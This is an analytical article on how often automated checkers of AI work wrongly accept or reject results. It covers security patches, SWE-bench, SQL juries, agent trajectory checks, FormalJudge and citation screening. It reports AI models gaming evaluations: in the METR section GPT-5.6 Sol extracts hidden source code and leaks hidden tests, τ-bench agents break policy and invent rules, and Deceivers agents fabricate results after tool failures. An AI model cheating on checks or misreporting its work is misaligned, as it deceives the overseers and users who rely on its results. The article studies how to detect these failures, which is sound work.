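Finding false accepts requires checking the patches that passed against a stricter standard. Researchers at Northwestern University did this for 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects, as Help Net Security reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). Benchmarks of this kind often use a single test, which passes a patch if the program no longer crashes on the input that used to crash it. The researchers also ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix.

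The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs, but its patches passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61%. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. For one bug in the programming language PHP, a bad patch throws an error whenever the inputs look unusual. This prevents the crash but also breaks some function calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

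About a third of the patches that passed the crash test were wrong, but the false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong patches that passed, is much higher. By the maintainers' tests, about 39% of all patches were wrong, while only 10% failed the crash test. If every patch that satisfied the maintainers also stopped the crash, the 10% that failed were all wrong, and another 29% were wrong but passed. That gives a false-accept rate of 29/39, or about 74%.

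These figures assume the maintainers' tests are correct, but the SWE-bench audits found faulty tests that also came from maintainers' pull requests. Some of the patches counted as wrong may therefore be fine. The Northwestern team found at least one such case, in which an agent wrote a correct fix along with its own test, the new test clashed with the maintainers' test file, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

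One way around this is to ask the maintainers themselves. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers whether they would accept AI-written patches into their code. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench projects, which together supply 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

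People are noisy checkers too. METR mixed the original human patches in with the AI-written ones, and the maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already adopted them. After METR scaled its results to that baseline, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI-written patches was still, on average, about 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not written to detect. Others broke existing code or did not fix the issue, and these are false accepts in the full sense. METR describes the share with basic functional errors only as "a meaningful chunk", so half is better read as an upper limit on how many passing patches were really defective. A higher pass rate also did not always mean better work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests considerably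 more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more basic functional errors in its patches.

### What it costs to run the tests

*Auditing DeepSWE*, a post about a benchmark of 113 coding tasks, reports the cost of running each task's tests on its gold patch to confirm that the patch passes. One cheap rented machine, working on ten tasks at a time, finished the set in under an hour for under a dollar, or less than 0.9 cents per task. Each task took at most about five minutes on average.

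By comparison, Li and colleagues paid 1.2 cents for a verdict from GPT-6 Astra and waited about two seconds for it. Running tests is not obviously cheaper than asking a model, and it can be far slower. The comparison favors the model, because those verdicts were on much shorter material than a patch and the code around it. Still, a deterministic check can take noticeable time if it involves building a large program and running its test suite, rather than just comparing two numbers.

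On the auditor's first run, all 113 tasks failed because of a fault in the auditor's set-up, which every task shared, rather than in the benchmark. A false-alarm rate of 100% is easier to notice than one of 10%, where the set-up rejects one correct patch in ten.

Checking that the gold patch passes is sensible, but it finds only the tests that no solution can satisfy. It would not have found the pylint fault, because the gold patch contains the function name that its own tests import. Mostly, people have had to find faults of that kind. Having six engineers review each of 138 tasks takes at least 828 reviews, and having five review each of 286 takes 1,430. Even at a few minutes per review, this costs far more than the computing. OpenAI expects the work to get cheaper as models do more of the inspection.

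### A jury for database queries

All these tests exist because a programmer had already fixed the bug. But when an analyst asks a model for a new database query, nobody has written a correct version to compare it with. Ullah and Serwadda, who prefer unanimous juries, measured how well such juries catch wrong queries without one.

The researchers wrote 82 requests for an imaginary online shop with six tables (users, products, categories, orders, order items and reviews), ranging from simple filters to nested queries. Fifteen open models, which anyone can download and run, each wrote one query per request in SQL, the standard database language. The six most accurate models supplied the 492 candidate queries (6 × 82) and also served as the jurors. A juror saw the request, the table layout and a candidate query, and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

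Ullah and Serwadda used a deterministic check to determine which queries were actually correct. They generated ten databases with different contents and ran both the candidate and a human-written reference query on each. A candidate counted as correct only if its results matched the reference results on all ten, after a program had standardized row order and number format.

Testing a query on ten databases is much safer than testing it on one. Suppose the request is for the number of customers who ordered in March, and the candidate query counts orders instead. The two numbers agree on a database in which nobody ordered twice. If a wrong query matches by luck on half of all databases, and the ten are independent, it matches on all ten about once in a thousand times. But if the error matters only in rare circumstances and the query matches on 95% of databases, it passes all ten tests 60% of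 the time. Some of the labels may therefore mark wrong queries as correct.

The researchers tried every possible jury of one to six members, 63 in all. A jury accepted a query only if every member called it correct.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Under this rule each juror has a veto. Suppose every juror accepts a share *a* of the correct queries and a share *w* of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. A jury of *n* then accepts

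$$a^n \ \text{of the correct queries and}\ w^n \ \text{of the wrong ones}$$

so its false-alarm rate is 1 − *a*ⁿ, which rises with every added juror, and its false-accept rate is *w*ⁿ, which falls.

A lenient juror might reject 2% of correct queries and accept 60% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, three such jurors who must agree unanimously reject 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of correct queries and accept 0.6³ = 21.6% of wrong ones. With three strict jurors, who each reject 10% of correct queries and accept 20% of wrong ones, the jury rejects 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of correct queries and accepts 0.2³ = 0.8% of wrong ones.

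| Independent jurors | Lenient: false alarms | Lenient: false accepts | Strict: false alarms | Strict: false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 22% | 27% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% | 41% | 0.03% |

Extra votes are well worth adding when jurors are lenient. With strict jurors, most of the benefit comes from the second juror, and adding more mainly causes the jury to reject correct queries. Youden's J (the acceptance rate for correct queries minus the rate for wrong ones) rises from 0.70 with one strict juror to 0.77 with two, then falls to 0.72 with three and 0.59 with five.

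Whether to add a juror anyway depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are wrong. Going from two strict jurors to three catches about 3 more wrong queries but also sends about 73 more correct ones to a human reviewer. This is worthwhile only if the damage from a wrong query is more than about 23 times the cost of a review, before counting the cost of running the third juror. For the second juror, the threshold is about 5 times.

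### What the juries did

Ullah and Serwadda present their results as charts, so the rates below are approximate readings. For the larger juries, they describe the rates only in words.

| Jurors | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to 100% for the most lenient judges, clearly less for others | Over 60% for the most lenient judges |
| 2 or 3 | Just under 100% for the best juries | Below about 60% for the best juries |
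| 4 or 5 | Lower | Low, and similar for most juries |

The best single judges were OpenAI's open models gpt-oss:120b and gpt-oss:20b, each with a J just under 0.4. A judge like the lenient juror above has a J of 0.38. If 10% of queries are wrong, 6.4% of the queries it accepts are still wrong, which is a modest improvement given that it has to read every query.

The pairs and triples did only slightly better. If the jurors' errors had been independent, J would have risen from 0.38 to 0.60 with two lenient jurors and 0.73 with three. The gain was probably small because the jurors tended to miss the same wrong queries. Weak additional jurors don't fully explain it, since the first pair on the researchers' list consists of the two best single judges. Those two come from the same developer and model family, so some overlap in their errors is unsurprising.

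Shared errors weaken a veto, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose every juror misses the mistake in 30% of the wrong queries, perhaps because they all misread the request in the same way. Each juror independently accepts 43% of the other wrong queries. Each still accepts 60% of all wrong queries, but three together now accept about 36% instead of 22%. Adding more jurors like these can't bring the figure below 30%. That would take a juror with a different blind spot or a different kind of check. Panels that vote by other rules have the same weakness, which researchers have since measured directly. If jurors also reject the same correct queries, however, false alarms rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

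The overlap in the SQL study was evidently incomplete, since false accepts fell to a low level with four or five jurors. But those juries also accepted fewer correct queries, so their J was not much better.

### Which models sit on the jury

Ullah and Serwadda picked jurors by how well they write queries, reasoning that teams are more likely to trust a reviewer who is a good coder. Their results only partly support this choice. The two gpt-oss models were good at both writing and judging, and juries with weaker writers were often near the bottom. But the worst single judge, codegemma:7b, was among the five models that answered almost all the requests correctly. For most writers' queries, its J was close to zero or negative, so its approval carried no information or was slightly misleading. Writing a query and spotting a mistake in someone else's are evidently different skills, so a team should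 test potential jurors on how well they spot mistakes.

Results also depended on which model wrote the queries. On queries by codellama:34b, the weakest of the six models at writing them, gpt-oss:120b achieved a J above 0.8, twice its overall score. When codellama:34b judged its own queries, its J was about zero. The strongest models judged their own queries well, but a model that misunderstood the request when writing a query may well misunderstand it again when checking. The researchers advise any team that uses one model for its SQL to test juries on that model's queries.

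That advice is sound, but the figures for single writers are imprecise because five of the six writers got nearly everything right, leaving very few wrong queries on which to measure false accepts. If a writer made 4 mistakes in 82 queries, each one the jury misses adds 25 percentage points to the jury's false-accept rate, and a J close to 1 may mean only that the jury caught all four. The jurors are also small models by current standards. Stronger models would probably judge better, but their errors may not overlap any less.

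### Majority votes, fees and delays

The researchers rejected majority voting without testing it, arguing among other things that a majority can amplify a shared bias. Unanimity can never produce more false accepts than a majority vote of the same jury, because any query that every juror accepts also wins a majority. But a majority vote raises far fewer false alarms. Three independent strict jurors voting by majority would reject 3% of correct queries and accept 10% of wrong ones, and both rates are lower than a single strict juror's. Three lenient jurors would accept 65% of wrong queries, which is worse than one lenient juror alone, because each is more likely than not to accept a wrong query. With judges as lenient as some of those in the study, unanimity was the safer choice.

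Ullah and Serwadda did not try to reduce cost or latency either. Calling the jurors in turn and stopping at the first veto would save only a few calls, because a good query needs every juror's approval and most queries are good. With three strict jurors and 10% wrong queries, the average is about 2.6 calls per query instead of 3, and the user has to wait for the jurors one after another.

GitHub tested a related arrangement on the cheaper tier of its AI code reviewer, which reads proposed changes and comments on mistakes. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub replaced the single reviewer with several independent model runs combined into one review. If the combined review keeps every problem that any run reports, it resembles a unanimous jury, in which one objection is enough. In live use, recall (the share of problems found)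 rose by 13.6% relative to the single reviewer, and the cost per review fell by 8%, presumably because each run was cheaper than the review it replaced. GitHub inferred recall from how much human review was still necessary, so it is a rougher measure than ten seeded databases.

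## Checking what an agent did against written rules

An AI *agent* uses tools to click, search, edit files and change records, often over dozens of steps. Its final message is poor evidence of what it did, so a checker needs the state the agent left behind and the log of its actions, which researchers call a *trajectory*.

The simplest method is an *end-state check*. Suppose a customer of the online shop asks for a $60 refund on one order. When the agent finishes, a program reads the database and passes the run if that order shows a $60 refund and nothing else has changed. τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, relies largely on such checks.

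End-state checks raise a false alarm when the agent does the job in a way the rule's author did not foresee, such as splitting a refund into two payments of $30. A looser rule can fix this. The checks also wrongly accept a run when the agent reaches the right records by a forbidden route, such as refunding the money without confirming who the customer is. No rule about the end state can fix this second error, because the permitted route leaves the same records.

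### Rules, model judges and human labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents built on four models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums and working in business software. Six experts labelled the runs as successes or failures, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 model judges. The table gives error rates on the 1,106 test runs for the rules and for the most precise judge.

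| Checker | False alarms | False accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' rules | 44% | 4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 17% | 13% |

(The paper reports precision and recall. The rates above follow from those figures and from its tables, which imply that 295 of the test runs succeeded.)

The rules rejected almost half of the good runs, some for trivial reasons. In one task, agents had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent named the right park in a full sentence and failed because the rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park". The rules also wrongly rejected some agents' runs more often than others'. On the WebArena benchmark, they gave Qwen2.5-VL a higher success rate than GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts gave GPT-4o the higher rate (42.3% to 33.3%).

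The GPT-4o judge raised far fewer false alarms than the rules but accepted more than three times as many failed runs. Since almost three-quarters of all runs were failures, 30% of the runs it accepted had failed, compared with 16% for the rules. Sometimes it accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, the agent had to buy a box of cereal but left it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. A program that checked whether an order had been placed would have caught this error.

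Strictness varies among both rules and judges. On WorkArena, where the tasks take place in one company's business software, the rules rejected only 8% of good runs and accepted no bad ones. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested another judge, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, on the same collection of runs and found it about as strict as the rules. On WebArena, the judge accepted 58% of the good runs and the rules accepted 54%.

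Newer models can also make a judge stricter. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing judge. On 140 labelled runs, false accepts fell from 45% to 10%, but false alarms, where the judge rejects a good run, rose from 24% to 44%. Their own system writes a list of criteria before it sees the run, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Its false-accept rate was 1%, which they highlight in the abstract as a false-positive rate "near zero", but it rejected 32% of the good runs.

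The human labels can be disputed too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had marked as successes and counted 8 of them as failures. If that share held for all 295 successes, about 79 would be failures. Even if the rules had rejected all 79, they would still have rejected 24% of the remaining good runs, so the rules do raise false alarms, though possibly fewer than the table suggests.

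*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller audit with a similar result. People reviewed the verdicts of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They found no false accepts, but two reviewers agreed that the scripts had rejected 34 good runs. In one, the agent had put a new column in position D of a spreadsheet, but the script checked only column C. In another, the agent had typed commands, but the script required it to use the menus.

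### The right result by a forbidden route

That audit found no false accepts, but checking the steps an agent took can reveal many. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) gave GPT-5 the transcripts of τ-bench runs and the policy the agents had to follow. Depending on the agent and the domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had passed contained at least one violation. Mistral-Large-3 solved 68% of the retail tasks under τ-bench's scoring, but only 16% when runs with violations counted as failures. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 61% to 27%, which put it ahead of Mistral-Large-3.

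These numbers overstate how often agents took a forbidden route, because many of the violations were in what the agents said. In the airline runs, actions that broke policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations and 24% of Mistral's. Much of the rest was invented policies, wrong refund sums and made-up flight details. A customer who is told a false rule has a fair complaint, but the agent may still have changed the records properly. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This measures the precision of the flags, not how many violations GPT-5 missed.

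Some rule breaches hardly matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on τ², a successor to τ-bench. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In other cases, an agent correctly added $248 and $259 without using the required calculator. An operator who fails every run that breaks a rule would reject nearly all of these runs, so someone has to decide which breaches should lead to rejection.

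Model judges also make mistakes when applying such rules. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer service in regulated industries, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on 120 runs with one expert's. The judge rejected 4 of the 27 runs that the expert passed (15%) and accepted 10 of the 93 that the expert failed (11%). Because the expert failed most of the runs, those 10 made up 30% of the 33 that the judge accepted. The researchers used the same runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

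A program can check an agent's actions against a list of correct actions written in advance. The verifier in *ARE* (2025) does this and also checks their order and timing. On 450 runs that people had labelled, it accepted 95% of the good runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were good. A model given the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt was too lenient.

### What passes hid in METR's tests

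In June 2026 the same problem made a prominent measurement almost unusable. METR (2026) was estimating the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. (It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.)

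METR found that the model often cheated, meaning it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. A checker that looks only at the final submission would pass such work. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

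| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The estimate varies this much because much of the information about a horizon this long comes from the few very long tasks in the set. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of those tasks with no data. None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Cheating that METR did not detect also still counts as a success. METR calls none of the figures a robust measurement, and it instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

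### From a written rule to a proof

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to check a trajectory without leaving the verdict to a model. They object that a model judge is itself probabilistic, which makes its supervision of other models unreliable too. In their system, FormalJudge, a model answers small factual questions, and Z3, a *solver* (a program that settles logical formulas), combines the answers. The formulas are written in Dafny, a programming language for code that a computer can prove correct.

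The paper's example is a trip to Paris on an $800 budget, with the rule that if the traveller flies, the "hotel must start on arrival day". The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March and a hotel for $300 starting on 15 March.

1. *Decomposition.* A model breaks the request into small facts that the log can settle, such as whether there is a flight, when it lands, when the hotel stay begins and what everything costs.
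2. *Extraction.* A program reads whatever it can from structured records, such as dates and prices. A model answers the remaining questions and sees only the relevant part of the log for each.
3. *Translation.* A model turns the requirement into a formula.
4. *Proof.* The solver takes the formula and the extracted values and determines whether the run complies.

For the hotel, the formula is

$$\text{flight booked} \Rightarrow \text{check-in date} \ge \text{arrival date}$$

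The run includes a flight, and 15 March is before 16 March, so the run fails. The $750 total is within the budget, but a run has to satisfy every formula.

The solver reached the right verdict from a wrong formula. "On arrival day" means that the two dates are equal, but the formula also allows the hotel booking to start later. If the agent had booked the hotel from 18 March, the traveller would have had nowhere to sleep for two nights, and the solver would still have proved that the booking complied. The solver has access only to the formula, so it cannot detect that the sentence was translated badly.

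### What the experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on three benchmarks, using runs by seven agent models. Every method used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table shows average accuracy over the seven agents.

| Benchmark | What the checker looks for | Plain judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
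| VitaBench | Broken constraints in deliveries, bookings and travel | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Invented results after a tool failure | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 16.6% over model judges, but the gains in its results are in percentage points and average 17.7 over the 21 combinations of benchmark and agent. They range from 8.6 points on VitaBench to 28.3 on Deceivers.

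FormalJudge gains so much on Deceivers because one of its formulas closely matches how the researchers produced the deceptive runs, which was by breaking the agent's tools or feeding it irrelevant files. FormalJudge asks 15 set questions about each run, and the formula marks a run as deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a substantive answer anyway without disclosing the problem. In one case, a PDF reader crashed and the agent wrote a polished policy memo about a document it had never opened. The plain judge called this honest, but the formula marked it as deceptive. Because the formula matches the test so closely, the result is weak evidence that FormalJudge can catch kinds of deception that nobody anticipated. VitaBench has more varied constraints, so it is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

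The reference labels also limit what the accuracy figures mean. According to the main text, the labels are majority votes by three frontier models, but according to the appendix, Claude Opus 4.5 alone labelled the VitaBench runs. A high score on VitaBench therefore means agreement with a model's judgment, which FormalJudge is supposed to improve on. The Deceivers labels are more reliable because they are based on whether the tools worked. The main results are accuracies, so they do not separate false alarms from false accepts.

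### Does the proof replace judgment?

FormalJudge is deterministic only in its last step, the solver's proof. A wrong fact or a bad formula gives a wrong verdict even if the proof is sound, and Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to decomposition and extraction. On VitaBench the system ends with an "aggregator" model, so the solver may not determine the final verdict. The claim that FormalJudge is immune to persuasion is also too strong, because a model has to read the agent's own text to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem.

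The solver has little to do once the facts have been extracted. For the Paris trip, it compares two dates and two sums of money, which a few lines of ordinary code would do just as reliably. Zhou and colleagues reply that code can contain bugs and that a proof covers all possible inputs, but here the formula applies to the values from one run. FormalJudge beat the judge that wrote Python checks by 5 points on VitaBench and 19 on Deceivers. However, that judge did not get the small questions with their narrow context, so we can't tell whether Dafny or the questions made the difference. The appendix describes a baseline that extracts facts first and then has a model reason about them. This would help separate the two effects, but the main results don't include it.

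On Deceivers, a judge with only 7 billion parameters reached over 90% accuracy on runs by agents ten times its size. Much of this accuracy is probably due to the questions it was given. A small model can answer "Did a tool return an error?" from the log, however persuasive the agent's memo is.

There is separate evidence that a program's reliability as a check depends on the model that writes it. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested model-written checks on phone and desktop tasks. On the phone tasks, the checks had a false-accept rate of 17%, against 15% for a model judge that looked at the screen, and a false-alarm rate of 15%, against 30% for the judge. On the desktop tasks, the two methods had similar rates of both errors. The paper's own system, which inspects the application before writing a check, cut false accepts on the phone tasks to 8% but declined to decide on 18% of the runs.

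Longer lists of rules also produce more false alarms, because a run fails if it is judged to break any one rule. The same happens with a jury that must approve unanimously. If each of ten rules wrongly fails 1% of good runs, and these errors are independent, the full list would reject 9.6% of good runs.

The approach looks most useful where the same rules apply to thousands of runs, because a person can read each formula once, correct a mistake like the one about the hotel, and reuse the formula. If the facts also come straight from structured records, as a refund amount does, the verdict doesn't depend on a model and the check is fully deterministic. For a one-off request like the Paris trip, reviewing the formula would take about as long as checking the booking.

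Zhou and colleagues report time limits but no costs or running times. On Deceivers, the limits are 30 seconds for each question and 180 seconds for the Dafny step, so a run with 15 questions could take up to ten and a half minutes if the questions were sent one at a time. Li and colleagues paid 1.2 cents for a short verdict from GPT-6 Astra, and at that price 15 questions would cost about 18 cents. A small model would be far cheaper, and the Deceivers results suggest it could be good enough for questions this simple.

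## Screening papers for invented references

A reference in a scientific paper gives authors, a title, a year and a venue (the journal or conference). Public databases hold the same details for most published papers, so a program can look a reference up instead of judging whether it seems plausible. The check is still heuristic because every database has gaps.

Language models often make up references that look real, and some appear in published papers. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero's staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, each of which three to five expert reviewers had read. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 at three large conferences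 on language processing.

Conferences have begun to screen papers for invented references. ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, ran an automatic checker and rejected papers with confirmed inventions. Kim and colleagues note that the conference also reported a significant rate of false alarms. Their benchmark HALLMARK, first published in July 2026 and since revised, tests rules, database lookups and models on the same references.

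### What HALLMARK contains

The benchmark has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine and 1,490 are faulty in one of 14 ways. Kim and colleagues group the faults by how much work it would take a person to find them.

- *Easy (one check).* The reference has a DOI that leads nowhere, a venue that does not exist, placeholder authors such as "John Doe", or a year in the future. (A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that leads to a publication.)
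- *Medium (comparing several details).* Real authors appear with an invented title, or a real title with the wrong authors or the wrong venue. A preprint (a paper posted online before formal publication) appears as a conference paper. A working DOI belongs to a different paper. The details come from several papers, or most of the authors are missing.
- *Hard (a close or wide search).* The title is a word or two off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". A preprint has the wrong venue and year. The whole paper is a realistic invention.

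Most genuine entries cite papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering genuine entries. They had models write others, designed some by hand to evade particular checks, and took 108 from real incidents.

Labelling was mostly automatic because the researchers knew which details they had changed. They searched databases for each entry a model wrote and discarded the roughly 12% that matched a real paper. A later audit found 52 real papers still labelled "hallucinated", and the researchers corrected them. A jury would probably have made the same mistake, since the majority vote of three models was right on only 33% of those 52 papers, compared with 97.5% of 80 faulty references from real incidents.

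The benchmark includes a genuine reference only if its title appeared in at least two databases. A lookup can therefore confirm every genuine reference, which favours checkers that use lookups. Real reference lists also include books, reports and old papers that are harder to find.

### Rules, lookups and models on the same references

The table gives results for the 1,119 references in HALLMARK's development set, of which 606 are faulty. The last column assumes that 2% of references are faulty in ordinary use, the rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

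| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision of flags at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| bibtex-updater (rules and databases) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| Cascade from bibtex-updater to Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

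The DOI lookup checks whether a reference's DOI is registered, and a few fixed rules catch impossible years and placeholder names. The lookup misses most faults because a DOI still works when the reference gives the wrong author or venue. More than half of the genuine references have no DOI.

A model working alone can check a reference only against what it learned in training. That makes an invented conference easy to detect, but it often isn't enough to confirm exactly who wrote a paper. GPT-5.1 caught every invented venue but only 45% of the entries with the wrong authors. Smaller models were useless for this task, as four with 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged more than 94% of the genuine references.

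When 12 models voted, a simple majority caught 78% of faulty references and flagged 19% of genuine ones, which is worse on both counts than Sonnet 4.6 alone. Requiring 11 of the 12 to agree reduced false alarms to 4.7% but lowered detection to 49.5%.

The program bibtex-updater uses no language model. It works in three steps.

1. It looks for faults that need little searching, such as a dead DOI or a future year.
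2. It searches three databases for the title and first author, and scores each record it finds. Similarity of title counts for 70% of the score and overlap between the author lists for 30%.
3. It compares the best record with the reference field by field and returns a verdict, such as "authors differ" or "not found".

It reached no verdict on 14% of the references, usually because it found no record to base one on, and the table counts these as passes. Among the references it did judge, it caught 99.2% of the faulty ones and flagged 5.6% of the genuine ones. Most of the faulty references it missed were therefore ones it had not judged.

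### Why the best scores are upper bounds

Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the HALLMARK benchmark, and the faults in the benchmark partly match the program's steps. They therefore leave bibtex-updater and the cascades out of their ranking and treat those tools' scores as upper bounds.

Their tests on other references suggest that this caution is justified. One set comes from Walters and Wilder, who had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and then checked every reference by hand. On 341 of these references, bibtex-updater flagged 92.9% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the genuine ones. It flagged all 139 complete inventions, but only 3 of the 12 real papers cited with the wrong authors, compared with 98.5% of that type on HALLMARK. That difference is too large to put down to chance alone, even with only 12 cases.

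In biomedicine, the program reached a verdict on only 29% of 152 genuine references whose details the researchers had replaced with those in the official record. The false-alarm rate was 37.5% on a related set of biomedical and computer-science references whose details were left as originally collected, including authors' initials in place of first names. Editors in other fields should not expect the 5.1% or the 82.0% in the table.

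### Why searching made things worse

Letting GPT-5.1 search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, with up to five searches per reference, raised both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. These databases cover different and incomplete sets of papers, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

Papers from the ICML conference often have no DOI, so Crossref, a registry of DOIs, may have no record of a genuine ICML paper even when arXiv has the preprint. A model that searches only Crossref will then flag the paper as invented.

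GPT-5.1 already raised so many false alarms that searching added only about 7 percentage points to its false-alarm rate. The effect is clearer with Sonnet 4.6, whose rate in tests from the same month rose from 12.7% alone to 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater. The instructions for that test partly explain the increase, because they listed "not found" among the verdicts that suggest an invented reference.

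Access to a tool does not always lead to frequent false alarms. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 47.0% of genuine references in HALLMARK, but only 4.5% in Walters and Wilder's set. The genuine references in Walters and Wilder's set are journal articles that databases index well, so the model rarely had to interpret a failed search.

To isolate the cause, Kim and colleagues removed the model and had a program search the same three databases for every reference. The program counted a database as confirming a reference if the titles were at least 85% similar. The researchers then applied three rules to the same results.

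| Rule for flagging a reference | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| At least two have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three have no match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The three false-alarm rates add up to 0.98, which is the average number of databases, out of three, that lack a genuine paper. On average, each database therefore failed to match about a third of the genuine papers. Under the first rule, a gap in any one database causes a false alarm, just as one juror can block a unanimous verdict. Requiring all three to lack the paper cuts false alarms by a factor of 15.

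That remedy alone catches few faults, because a real title with the wrong authors still matches. A checker therefore needs a second rule that flags a reference when a database has the paper but lists different details. The program bibtex-updater combines the two rules. Kim and colleagues recommend that a reference missing from only one database be sent to a person rather than labelled invented.

The program must also distinguish a failed search from one that found no match. Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key during the tests, so the experiment used three databases instead of four. Outages and request limits can affect many references at once. In one comparison, better access to the databases reduced the share of references with at least one unfinished lookup from 53.7% to 10.0%. It also reduced the time per reference from 5.7 to 2.4 seconds, because the program spent less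 time retrying.

### What the second stage of the cascade adds

Another way to combine a program and a model is to put the program's findings in the model's prompt. When GPT-5.1 received bibtex-updater's verdict on every reference, its false-alarm rate fell from 41.1% to 14.4%, but its detection rate barely changed. Its answers often contradicted the program's correct verdicts. On references with the wrong authors, the program alone caught 98.5%, while the combination caught 48%.

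The cascade avoids this by keeping the program's verdicts. In the development set, bibtex-updater settled 882 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which could search databases. Sonnet classified 151 of them as faulty, cleared 2 and left 84 undecided. The version in the table also flags those 84.

These counts suggest that Sonnet contributed little to the excellent score. A program that flagged all 237 references without consulting a model would have had a detection rate of at least 99.0% and a false-alarm rate of at most 4.1%. Nearly all the references that bibtex-updater could not settle were faulty, which is likely in a benchmark that includes genuine papers only if they can be found.

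The comparison with bibtex-updater alone is also flawed. A cascade keeps all the false alarms from its first check, so its rate should be at least as high as that check's, yet the cascade's rate is 3.7% and bibtex-updater's is 5.1%. Bibtex-updater must have worked differently in the two tests. It flagged 384 references on its own as the cascade's first stage, compared with about 523 when Kim and colleagues tested it separately.

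The second stage was more useful in biomedicine, where bibtex-updater returned no verdict on about 108 of the 152 genuine references and Sonnet correctly cleared about 96 of those. The cascade had a false-alarm rate of 18.9%, far above 3.7%, but it returned a verdict on every genuine reference. The biomedical result is probably a better indication of what Sonnet contributes when the databases are incomplete.

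### What a conference would have to review

Suppose a conference checks 10,000 references, of which 200 are faulty.

| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 164 | 500 | 25% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 193 | 4,684 | 4% |

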